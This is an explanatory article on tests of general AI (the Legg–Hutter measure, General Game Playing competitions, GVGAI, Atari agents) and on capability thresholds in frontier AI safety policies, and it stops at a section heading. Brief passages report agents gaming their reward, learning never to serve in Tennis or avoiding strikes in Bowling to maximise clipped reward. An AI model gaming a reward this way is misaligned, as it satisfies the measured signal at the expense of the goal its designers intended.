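# How Tests of General AI Were Passed, Reread or Dropped, and What This Teaches About Capability Thresholds

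## What a test of generality measures and what a capability threshold is for

Generality, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including tasks the system was not built or trained for. A program that beats every human at chess but cannot learn draughts lacks this ability. Since 2005 researchers have set tests meant to show generality, such as playing any game from its written rules, playing dozens of video games, solving unfamiliar puzzles and passing as human in conversation. Since 2023 AI companies have also written capability thresholds into their safety policies. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards the company has promised, such as misuse filters, monitoring and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

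Researchers can change their minds about a test with few consequences. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems that researchers use to compare language models. Once the best models answer nearly all of them, researchers can move to harder problems and nothing else has to happen. But suppose a company has promised not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until certain protections are in place. Once a model reaches that level, the company has to put work and money into those protections and may have to delay the release by months.

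### The vocabulary of testing

GSM8K is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a benchmark's phenomenon, task and metric. In GSM8K the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Researchers cannot measure reasoning directly as they can a person's height, a comparison taken from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The score is therefore an indicator, a measurable stand-in for an ability or danger that cannot be measured directly.

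Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles large numbers. They also had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. One way to gather such evidence is to check that scores on tests of the same ability correlate with each other, and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities.

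A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of separation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical noise expected from a test of that size. For the size, the paper uses the square root of the number of questions, so that very large tests do not dominate. On a test of 1,000 questions, the index is about 0.89 if the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, but about 0.03 if the fifth-best scores 80%. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher. A high index alone does not mean that models have mastered the task, because the top models may all have similarly low scores, which the paper calls stagnation.

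A high score can also come from contamination, which occurs when a model sees test items during training. A model that has read a published answer key can repeat the answers without working anything out. Keeping the questions secret is the obvious remedy, though Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as saturated as public ones. Their comparison is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

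Three more terms concern how testers run a test. A human baseline is the human score they compare a system with, and it depends on who took part and how. In *AI GAMESTORE* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues recruited 106 people online and had each of them play ten unfamiliar games for two minutes each. Practised gamers with an hour each would have set a higher baseline. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The models in the same study were too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused each game every second, gave the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and collected its next moves. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A tester who tries several prompts and lets the model run code will often get a better result than one who asks once.

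### The Legg–Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to define generality mathematically comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Their informal definition of intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make it exact they let an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and a correct guess earns the reward. Almost any game or exam fits this form. The agent's score is then

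$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is an environment in E, the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is 2 to the power −K, which halves with every extra bit. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about one in a million, so success in the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much.

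Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its V for chess is very high, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. It scores below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that learner learns simple regularities in a great many environments.

Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. They called the result a definition and not a practical test, because no program can compute K, their measure of complexity, in general.

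The weighting has drawn most of the criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The "wide range" of environments is therefore in effect a small set of simple ones.

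Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found a deeper problem. The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine that runs the program. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant, but each environment's weight is exponential in K, so the shift can change the weight enormously. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that always takes the same first action scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do. They use a similar construction to prove that, under some weighting, the policy "do nothing" scores as close to the maximum as one likes. They regard such weightings as unnatural, but they knew of no successful way to identify a natural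 one.

Anyone who builds a practical test also has to decide which tasks count and how much, and a finite benchmark gives zero weight to everything outside it. Ying and colleagues reject universal weightings like Legg and Hutter's because most of the weight would fall on games that no human would build or enjoy. They propose weighting games by how likely people are to create and spread them. In practice, they sampled 7,500 titles from two online stores and kept the 100 that were popular, highly rated and that a player could reasonably try within a few minutes without special knowledge, so games that take weeks to learn got no weight.

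To combine the scores, they set the median human at 100 on each game, limited scores to between 1 and 10,000, and took the geometric mean, which drops sharply if the system fails any game. If a system scores 10,000 on one game and 1 on another, its ordinary average is about 5,000, fifty times the human level, but its geometric mean is exactly 100, the human level. Two people who agree on every score can therefore still disagree about whether the system is general if they average the scores differently.

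### The four parts of a capability threshold

A capability threshold concerns a particular dangerous ability, so setting one does not require weighing every task in the world, but it does require connecting a measurement to a decision. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compares the main options. A company could set its limit in computing power used for training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It could set a limit on risk itself, as aviation regulators do, but reliable estimates of AI risk do not yet exist. A limit on ability falls between these two, and the Forum reports that it has become the most common choice. Ability is still a proxy for risk, so the question of construct validity applies here too.

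The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such promises as "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level. A complete commitment specifies the feared ability, the evidence used, the person who decides, and the action that follows.

A threat model identifies the feared ability by working out how someone could use an AI system to cause a catastrophe, or how the system could cause one itself. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites state laws in California and New York that define a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

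Evidence about a dangerous ability is always indirect, because no company can let novices build a weapon to find out whether its model helps them. Companies rely instead on question sets and on trials that stop short of the real thing. Elicitation matters more here than on a leaderboard. A developer gains from a high benchmark score, but a high score on a dangerous-ability test brings obligations, so a weak test can suit the developer. For the same reason, some companies have considered whether they can rule a threshold out by showing with enough confidence that the model has not reached it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not do this for new models, or that a model had set off an early warning.

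Somebody then has to judge evidence that is often ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies' safety practices, found that recently updated policies sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. If two executives read the same test report differently, such a policy gives them no way to settle the disagreement.

Crossing a capability threshold usually leads to a further safety assessment, not an automatic ban. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a sequence in which the company then asks whether the model, with safeguards added, is safe enough to release or train further. The answer depends on what the company compares the model with. Some companies ask what their model adds to the tools already available. This method accounts for changes in the world,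 but a series of models could each add a little risk and together add a great deal, which the Forum calls "risk creep". Comparing with a fixed year avoids that problem but holds the company to a standard that its competitors may ignore.

### How common thresholds have become

The research organisation METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and G42. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. Eight included conditions for halting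 development, and seven addressed elicitation. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six signatories that have published no policy, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

These thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI defines its cyber threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the additional harm expected, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Many companies also rely on private tests that outsiders cannot check.

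Thresholds have meanwhile moved from voluntary promises into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds, and to comply with it. Companies design the framework themselves, but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law gives government bodies the power to verify what companies report. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on one point by requiring companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Its drafters evidently expected models to pass thresholds and wanted the next one defined in advance.

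### Four fates of a milestone

A milestone is a result that people name in advance, or treat afterwards, as a sign that AI has gained an ability. Tests of generality and capability thresholds both provide milestones, and four things can happen to a milestone.

A test of generality can be met as worded, when a system does what the text described and people accept that it has. It can also be met and then reread as showing something narrower. Many had expected that beating the world chess champion would require real intelligence, but ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Legg and Hutter were using the machine as their example of narrowness. Researchers can replace a test with a harder version, as has happened to the ARC-AGI puzzles, now in their third generation. Or they can lose interest and abandon it before any system meets it.

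Benchmarks are routinely passed, reread, replaced or abandoned, and rereading a result may even improve understanding. For a capability threshold, these four events have very different consequences. If a model meets the threshold as worded, the company must put the promised safeguards in place. If the company rereads the threshold after a model has arguably met it, it may never add those safeguards, even when the new reading is more sensible. If it replaces the threshold, it may be unclear which version applies to a model already in training. Abandoning the threshold removes the company's duty to act without reducing the danger. Anthropic's policy, for example, once listed cyber operations as an ability for which the company had yet to define a threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that the company dropped the category in February 2026 without having defined one, and that it still tests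 models for the ability but has made no commitment to act on the results.

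## Playing any game from its written rules: the General Game Playing competitions

The International General Game Playing Competition ran every year from 2005 to 2016 without anyone saying what a program would have to do to pass. Its main organiser was the Logic Group at Stanford University, led by Michael Genesereth. Entrants had to write a program that could receive the rules of a game it had never seen and play it well without human help. Genesereth objected that with machines like Deep Blue, people had done most of the work. Deep Blue's programmers had analysed chess long before the match, and the machine carried out their analysis. If nobody knows the rules until the game starts, the program has to do the analysis itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules* quotes him asking "where is the intelligence in artificial intelligence", in the program or in the programmer who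 wrote its recipe.

Thielscher (2011), in *General Game Playing in AI Research and Education*, credits the idea to the French researcher Jacques Pitrat, whose 1968 program could in principle learn any chess-like board game from its rules. In 1992 Barney Pell proposed METAGAME, in which a computer invents new chess-like games for other programs to play, and he later helped launch the 2005 competition. The competition went beyond chess-like games to include single-player puzzles, games for several players, games with simultaneous moves and games that reward cooperation.

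### How a match works

The rules arrive in the Game Description Language (GDL), a form of logic. It covers games with a finite number of positions and a fixed number of players, in which everybody can see the whole position. That leaves out dice and hidden cards. These lines, slightly simplified, come from a description of noughts and crosses:

```
init(cell(1, 1, blank))
legal(P, mark(R, C)) <= true(cell(R, C, blank)) & true(control(P))
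next(cell(R, C, x)) <= does(white, mark(R, C)) & true(cell(R, C, blank))
terminal <= line(x)
goal(white, 100) <= line(x)
```

The arrow means "if", and capital letters stand for any value. The first line makes the top left square blank at the start. The second allows player P to mark the square in row R and column C if that square is blank and it is P's turn. The third puts an x in a square in the next position if white marks that square while it is blank. The last two end the game when there is a line of x's and give white 100 points. Other rules define a line and award 50 points for a draw.

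Only a few words in a game's description, such as "legal", "next" and "goal", have a fixed meaning. An organiser could replace other words, such as "cell" and "mark", with nonsense words without changing the game, so a program cannot rely on them to recognise a board. Simple games need fewer than 50 lines, while chess may need several hundred (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013, *The International General Game Playing Competition*).

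A referee program called the game manager starts the match by sending each player its role, the rules and the lengths of two clocks. The start clock gives players time to study the rules, usually five or ten minutes, and the play clock gives them about a minute for each move. At each step the manager collects a move from every player, and a player who is waiting for its turn submits a move that does nothing. If a player misses the deadline, the manager chooses a legal move for it. The manager then works out the new position from the rules and sends each player the others' moves. At the end each player receives a score from 0 to 100. The scores need not add up to a fixed total, so both players in a cooperative game can earn 100.

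Between 10 and 15 teams entered in a typical year. The best eight from the preliminary rounds went on to a knockout, where each pair of programs usually played three different games. The organisers often altered familiar games, for example by putting draughts on a cylindrical board or having the programs play noughts and crosses on nine boards at once. A team that had prepared a good draughts program would therefore have gained little from it.

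### From rules of thumb to random playouts

A program that can apply the rules can list its legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to the end of the game. This works for noughts and crosses, which has about 5,000 positions. Chess has more than 10<sup>40</sup>, so a program has to stop looking ahead before the end and estimate how good the position is. Chess programmers write a formula for this estimate, based on things like the number of pieces left. Entrants in the competition could not write such a formula beforehand because they did not know what the game would be.

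The early programs used rules of thumb meant to suit any game. These favoured positions that gave the program many legal moves (known as mobility), left the opponent few, or resembled a winning position. Cluneplayer, written by Jim Clune, spent the start clock playing practice games to work out how much weight to give each rule. It won the 2005 competition.

Cluneplayer lost the 2006 final because of the same method. The game was a version of draughts in which a player who can capture must do so, and Cluneplayer had rated restricting its opponent's moves as very important. According to Genesereth and Björnsson, the best way it found to do this was to give away its own pieces, since a forced capture leaves the opponent little choice. Fluxplayer, from the Dresden University of Technology, became champion.

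In 2007 CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won with Monte Carlo tree search. This method estimates the value of a move by playing many simulated games, called playouts, to the end and averaging the scores. No formula for judging an unfinished position is necessary. The program stores the opening moves of its playouts in a tree, and each playout has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, choosing at each position a move that looks promising or that it has seldom tried.
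2. When it leaves the part of the game that it has stored, it adds a new position to the tree.
3. It plays from there to the end, choosing moves for all players largely at random.
4. It uses the final score to update the averages of the moves it passed through.

The first step needs a rule for dividing effort between good moves and neglected ones. The standard rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, chooses the move with the highest value of

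$$Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here Q(s, a) is the average score so far after playing move a in position s. N(s) is the number of playouts that have passed through s, and N(s, a) is the number of those that continued with a. The second term is a bonus for moves with few playouts, and C sets its size.

Suppose that a program has run 100 playouts from a position with three legal moves, and that C is 40.

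| Move | Playouts | Average score | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 11.1 | 66.1 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 27.1 | 67.1 |

The program tries move C next, although C has the lowest average, because ten playouts are weak evidence. If that playout ends in a loss, worth 0 points, C's average falls to 36.4 and its bonus to 25.9. Its total is then 62.3, so the program goes back to A. Most of the playouts therefore go to the moves that keep doing well. When the play clock runs out, the program can play the move with the best average.

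Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how odd random sampling seemed to game researchers. It deliberately leaves moves out, and they had learned since the 1950s to check every move in case a harmless-looking one hid an attack. But it worked much better in Go, and it suited the competition because it needs only the rules and the final score. Genesereth (2024), in *General Game Playing*, writes that the method turned general players from "curiosities" into programs capable of serious play. Świechowski, Park and colleagues (2015), in *Recent Advances in General Game Playing*, judged it the most influential technique for both board games and video games.

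| Year | Winner | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Cluneplayer | Jim Clune |
| 2006 | Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel, Michael Thielscher |
| 2007, 2008, 2012 | CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson, Hilmar Finnsson |
| 2009, 2010 | Ary | Jean Méhat, with Tristan Cazenave |
| 2011, 2013 | TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber |
| 2014 | Sancho | Steve Draper, Andrew Rose |
| 2015 | Galvanise | Richard Emslie |
| 2016 | WoodStock | Éric Piette |

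Once nearly everyone used playouts, speed mattered more, since a program that applies the rules faster can run more playouts in a minute. Later entrants used the start clock to translate the rules into a faster form or to look for structure in the game. Genesereth's example of such structure is Hodgepodge, two unrelated games played side by side. If one game offers 30 moves at each turn and the other 10, the combined game offers 300, and looking four moves ahead means examining about 8 billion sequences. A program that detects that the games are independent can search them separately and examine about 820,000.

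Thielscher found it surprising that learning methods did not dominate a field devoted to mastering new games, and he attributed this partly to the competition format. Programs had about ten minutes with each game and rarely played the same one twice, which left little opportunity for learning. A good result therefore showed that a program could search well in an unfamiliar game, but gave little evidence of whether it could improve with experience, which is also part of what people usually mean by generality.

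### The matches against humans and the end of the series

The organisers also held exhibition matches, called Carbon versus Silicon, between the winning program and a human. The human won the first match, and the computer won all the later ones that Genesereth and Björnsson report. IEEE Spectrum dates the human victory to 2005, although the organisers' review places the matches in "recent years". In 2012 CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty.

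A single opponent in a friendly match can't show how a program compares with people in general, or with strong players who have had an afternoon to learn the game. Still, several years before AlphaGo, a Go program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, programs were beating people at games that neither side had prepared for. Few people outside the field heard about CadiaPlayer's win, while AlphaGo's became one of the best-known events in the history of AI.

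WoodStock won the last competition, held that August, according to *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016), a notice from CRIL, the French laboratory where Piette was a doctoral student. The program translated a game's rules into constraints and looked for symmetries to avoid examining equivalent positions twice. CRIL also lists a form of the sampling described above among the program's main ideas. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2026) also gives 2016 as the competition's final year.

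It is less clear why the competitions stopped. Miernik and colleagues attribute the field's loss of popularity to the weaknesses of GDL. Programs had to carry out slow logical deductions to find the legal moves, which made large games unplayable. People describing a game also had to define everything from scratch, including arithmetic and the board, so complex games had very long descriptions. Another account is that the organisers suspended the series because it had largely succeeded in attracting researchers. That may be true, but their 2013 review does not suggest that the work was nearly finished. In it they proposed games with hidden information, games whose rules a program must work out from examples, and finally a "really general" version in which the program knows only its sensors, its possible actions and a meter showing how well it is doing. That version is close to the setting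 of Legg and Hutter's formula, and the organisers did not expect anyone to work on it soon.

Research on the problem continued after the contest. Ludii, a system that Piette, Cameron Browne and colleagues released in 2020, describes games with ready-made concepts instead of bare logic, so descriptions are shorter and run faster. It is meant to cover the traditional strategy games of all recorded history, and Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues (2026), in *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing*, count over 1,000 board games and puzzles in it. Its language, however, has several thousand keywords. Miernik and colleagues returned to a minimal language and report that it typically runs 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii. At Stanford, Genesereth still teaches logic programming through a popular course on general game playing.

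### AlphaZero and stronger play at fewer games

DeepMind used a different approach in AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, more than a year after the last competition. AlphaZero kept the tree search but replaced the random playouts with a neural network that estimates who is winning and which moves are worth searching. The network learned only from games against itself. The same method produced programs for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go that were stronger than the best specialised programs of the time.

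People still had to prepare AlphaZero for each game. DeepMind's researchers decided how to present the board to the network and how to number the possible moves. The chess network had 4,672 move outputs and the Go network had 362. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, using thousands of specialised chips, whereas a competition entrant ran on an ordinary computer and had ten minutes. The *Scientific American* opinion article *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* points out that a trained AlphaZero cannot play any game it has not learned.

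Whether AlphaZero counts as more general than CadiaPlayer depends on whether one judges the learning method or the finished program. AlphaZero's method can reach superhuman strength in many board games if engineers adapt it and train it for each one, but the finished chess program plays only chess. CadiaPlayer could start playing an unknown game within minutes, though it would have been expected to lose to a good chess computer. CadiaPlayer better fits the definition of generality used so far, which requires a system to do well at tasks it was not trained for. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned how games work without being given their rules and also played Atari video games, but it too needed long training for each game.

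### Video games with a simulator in place of written rules

The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, moved the problem to simple two-dimensional arcade games. According to *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016), the organisers wrote the games in a language of their own but did not show the descriptions to the entrants. A program received the positions of the objects on the screen, with a number for each type of object, and had 40 milliseconds to choose an action. It was not told what the objects did or how to win, but it could use a simulator to try out actions and predict their probable results.

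The two competitions therefore tested different things. A program in the Stanford contest had to build a working model of the game from its written rules. In the video game contest, the organisers supplied the model, and the program had to use it well under extreme time pressure. Teams could practise on public games and submit programs to a server that tested them on ten hidden ones. Another ten secret games decided the final ranking, so teams could not tune their programs to them.

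The General Video Game AI contest had 14 entries in 2014 and more than 70 in 2015. Adrien Couëtoux won the first year with a tree search, and a different mixture of search and rules of thumb won each of the three legs in 2015. On average the winners won about half of their games, and the organisers concluded that the problem was far from solved. *General Video Game AI: a Multi-Track Framework* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes later additions, including a contest without the simulator and others for programs that design games or levels.

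Researchers returned to written rules when they tested language models. For *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) translated the rules of 118 of these games into English and drew each position as a grid of characters. The model received the rules and the current grid and chose one action at a time, with no simulator and, in the main experiment, no memory of earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, won about 10% of its attempts across 540 levels. The researchers then compared nine models on six of the games, with 25 attempts at each game. The table shows some of the win rates, from a 2026 update of the paper, and adds a simple average.

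| Player | Aliens | Boulder Dash | Escape | Sokoban, levels by people | Sokoban, generated levels | Zelda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Couëtoux's 2014 search program | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |
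| Basic Monte Carlo tree search | 100 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 32 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the search programs did best overall and that the benchmark is "very far from being solved", but their numbers support a milder conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash has the same average as the best search program, even though it had no simulator to consult. It did better at Escape and Sokoban, where planning matters, and worse at Aliens, a shooting game. All nine models failed completely at Boulder Dash, which combines large levels, fast enemies and boulders that can trap a careless player.

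The scores also probably understate what models can do now. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model in the comparison, was built for speed and low cost. Giving models a record of earlier moves made no statistically significant difference, but the researchers left Gemini 3 Flash out of that experiment to save money. The models also couldn't write and run a program to search for a solution, which is an obvious approach to Sokoban. A better harness might reduce some of the failures. In lost games, models walked into walls for an average of 137 steps in a row, compared with 14 in games they won, and a model with no memory cannot detect that it is repeating a move.

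### Ranking entrants without a pass mark

One diagnosis of the Stanford series is that a contest which only ranks its entrants can be dropped but never passed. Somebody wins every year, however weak or strong the field is. Cluneplayer won in 2005 and WoodStock in 2016, but the titles alone do not show that the programs improved, which we know because Genesereth and Björnsson say that later players easily beat the early ones. No amount of improvement would have led to an announcement that computers could now play any game from its rules, because nobody had said how well a program would have to play, or at which games.

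The diagnosis is too strong in one respect. The organisers could have announced a pass mark at any time, and the exhibition matches came close to providing one. If they had said in 2005 that a program would pass when it beat a human at a game new to both, CadiaPlayer would have met that condition by 2012 at the latest. Critics would have asked who the human was and which games the organisers had chosen, and some would have reread the result as a success for fast search. A pass mark would still have given people a definite, dated claim to argue about, though it would not have settled whether the programs were generally intelligent.

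A test needs a pass mark as well as a score. The video game contest reported an absolute measure, that its winners won about half their games, but it did not say what proportion would count as success. Even if a winner had reached 90%, someone could have replied that general players ought to win 95%. The Scientific American article comes nearer to a standard. It proposes a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, in which an AI receives the rules in English as the game starts and fails if it breaks one. The skill requirement is much vaguer, because the AI must master any strategy game but the article does not say how well it has to play.

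The organisers can fairly reply to these criticisms that they set up the competition to promote research and never promised a verdict. It did well by that standard. After six years, Thielscher could point to research groups around the world, regular workshops, a special issue of a journal and university courses in several countries. A ranking suits this purpose because it keeps rewarding improvement after any fixed target would have been passed. The results outside the field were more modest, and Genesereth and Björnsson admitted in 2013 that the technology was not yet widely used there.

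The reply works less well for the larger claims that researchers attached to these contests. Perez-Liebana and colleagues called their problem an approximation of general artificial intelligence, which raises the question of when a program has solved it. The lack of an answer did little harm in a research contest, and the Stanford series could end without anyone deciding whether programs had succeeded. A safety policy, however, needs a pass mark because someone has to act when a model reaches it.

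## One agent and many video games: from Atari scores to general-purpose players

Research on Atari video games had a pass mark that anyone could check, which the General Game Playing competitions lacked. A program had to outscore a human at every game in a fixed set, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 did so at all 57. Whether this result shows generality depends on what "plays many games" means. It can mean that one learning algorithm works for many games, though engineers train a fresh copy for each, that one trained network plays them all, or that an agent plays well at games it has never seen. Only playing unseen games fits the definition of generality used so far, but people have described all three in much the same words.

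### Atari games as a test bed

The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. The program receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen image up to 60 times a second and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) chose these games because they were varied and challenging for people. Outside companies had also designed the games, so researchers could not have shaped the tasks to suit their own methods.

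The researchers adjusted their learning methods on five games and then tested them on 50 others, picked at random from a list of 123. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the 50, a weakness that testing on the five alone would have missed. Although the researchers hadn't adjusted their settings on the test games, the program still practised each one for 5,000 plays before its score counted.

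In early results, learning programs beat simple policies, such as pressing buttons at random or holding down one button, in only 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, the best policy was never to serve, because this avoided losing points.

### The human-normalised score

Raw scores from different games cannot be averaged sensibly, because a perfect game of Pong is worth 21 points and a good game of Video Pinball is worth millions. Researchers therefore convert each score to a percentage:

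$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* scores game play on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%. Subtracting the random score matters because some games reward almost any button-pressing. In Atlantis, random play earns about 22,000 points and the tester earned about 29,000, so without the subtraction a random player would score 76% of human level.

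The average of these percentages can still mislead. Suppose an agent scores 100% at nine games and 0% at a tenth, for a mean of 90%. If further training raises one of the nine to 300%, the mean rises to 110%, which sounds better than human, but the agent still cannot play the tenth game. One remedy is to cap each game's score at 100% before averaging. The capped mean stays at 90% until the agent improves at the tenth game.

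The result also depends on which human's score is used in the formula. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained an agent that scored 28,015 at Asterix, where random play earns about 269. The table compares the agent's score with the tester's, the world record they found, and the score Bellemare and colleagues reported for a beginner.

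| Human | Human's score at Asterix | Agent's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner new to Atari games | 620 | 7,894% |
| Professional games tester | 8,503 | 337% |
| World record holder | 1,000,000 | 2.8% |

The agent played the same way in all three rows, yet someone could truthfully describe it as 79 times as good as a human or as less than a thirtieth as good.

### DQN, MuZero and Agent57

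DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. DeepMind used the same algorithm, network design and settings for every game, but trained a separate network for each.

The network looks at the last four frames and estimates, for each joystick action, how many points the agent will eventually collect if it takes that action now. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. After each step the algorithm moves the estimate for the chosen action towards a target:

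$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and Q(s′, a′) is the network's estimate for taking action a′ there. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later points count for less. If the agent earns 1 point, its highest estimate in the new situation is 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. DQN also stores its experiences and learns from random samples of them, because successive frames are so similar that learning from them in order makes training unstable.

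DeepMind described DQN's level of play as comparable to the tester's. DQN exceeded 75% of the tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull for some time before earning any points.

DQN treated every gain as one point so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring. In Bowling, according to Toromanoff and colleagues, an agent of this kind counts the reward of 300 for ten strikes in a row as 1. It therefore learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one, which maximises its reward but not the game's score.

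By 2019 the best programs far exceeded the tester at most games and failed completely at a few. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, beat the tester at 51 of 57 games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) focused on the failures, which had two main causes. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to find its first reward. In Skiing, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but learns the total only at the end, so the agent has to work out which of its many moves led to penalties.

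Agent57 makes up for the lack of rewards with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learns 32 policies at once, ranging from ones that explore heavily to ones that pursue only points. They also differ in their discount, from 0.99, which makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, to 0.9999, for roughly 10,000. A controller chooses a policy for each play, using a rule related to the one that guides Monte Carlo tree search. The rule favours policies that have done well recently but keeps trying the others. In Skiing the controller soon settled on the long horizon. Using such a long horizon for every game had made an earlier agent unstable.

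| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Capped mean | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human baseline | 51 | 57 |

MuZero has a higher mean and median score than Agent57, although it failed at more games. Its score of 27,469% at Beam Rider adds about 480 percentage points to its mean, while at Venture it did no better than random play. The number of games passed is more relevant to a claim about generality, and by that measure Agent57 passed the test as worded.

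### The dispute over the human baseline

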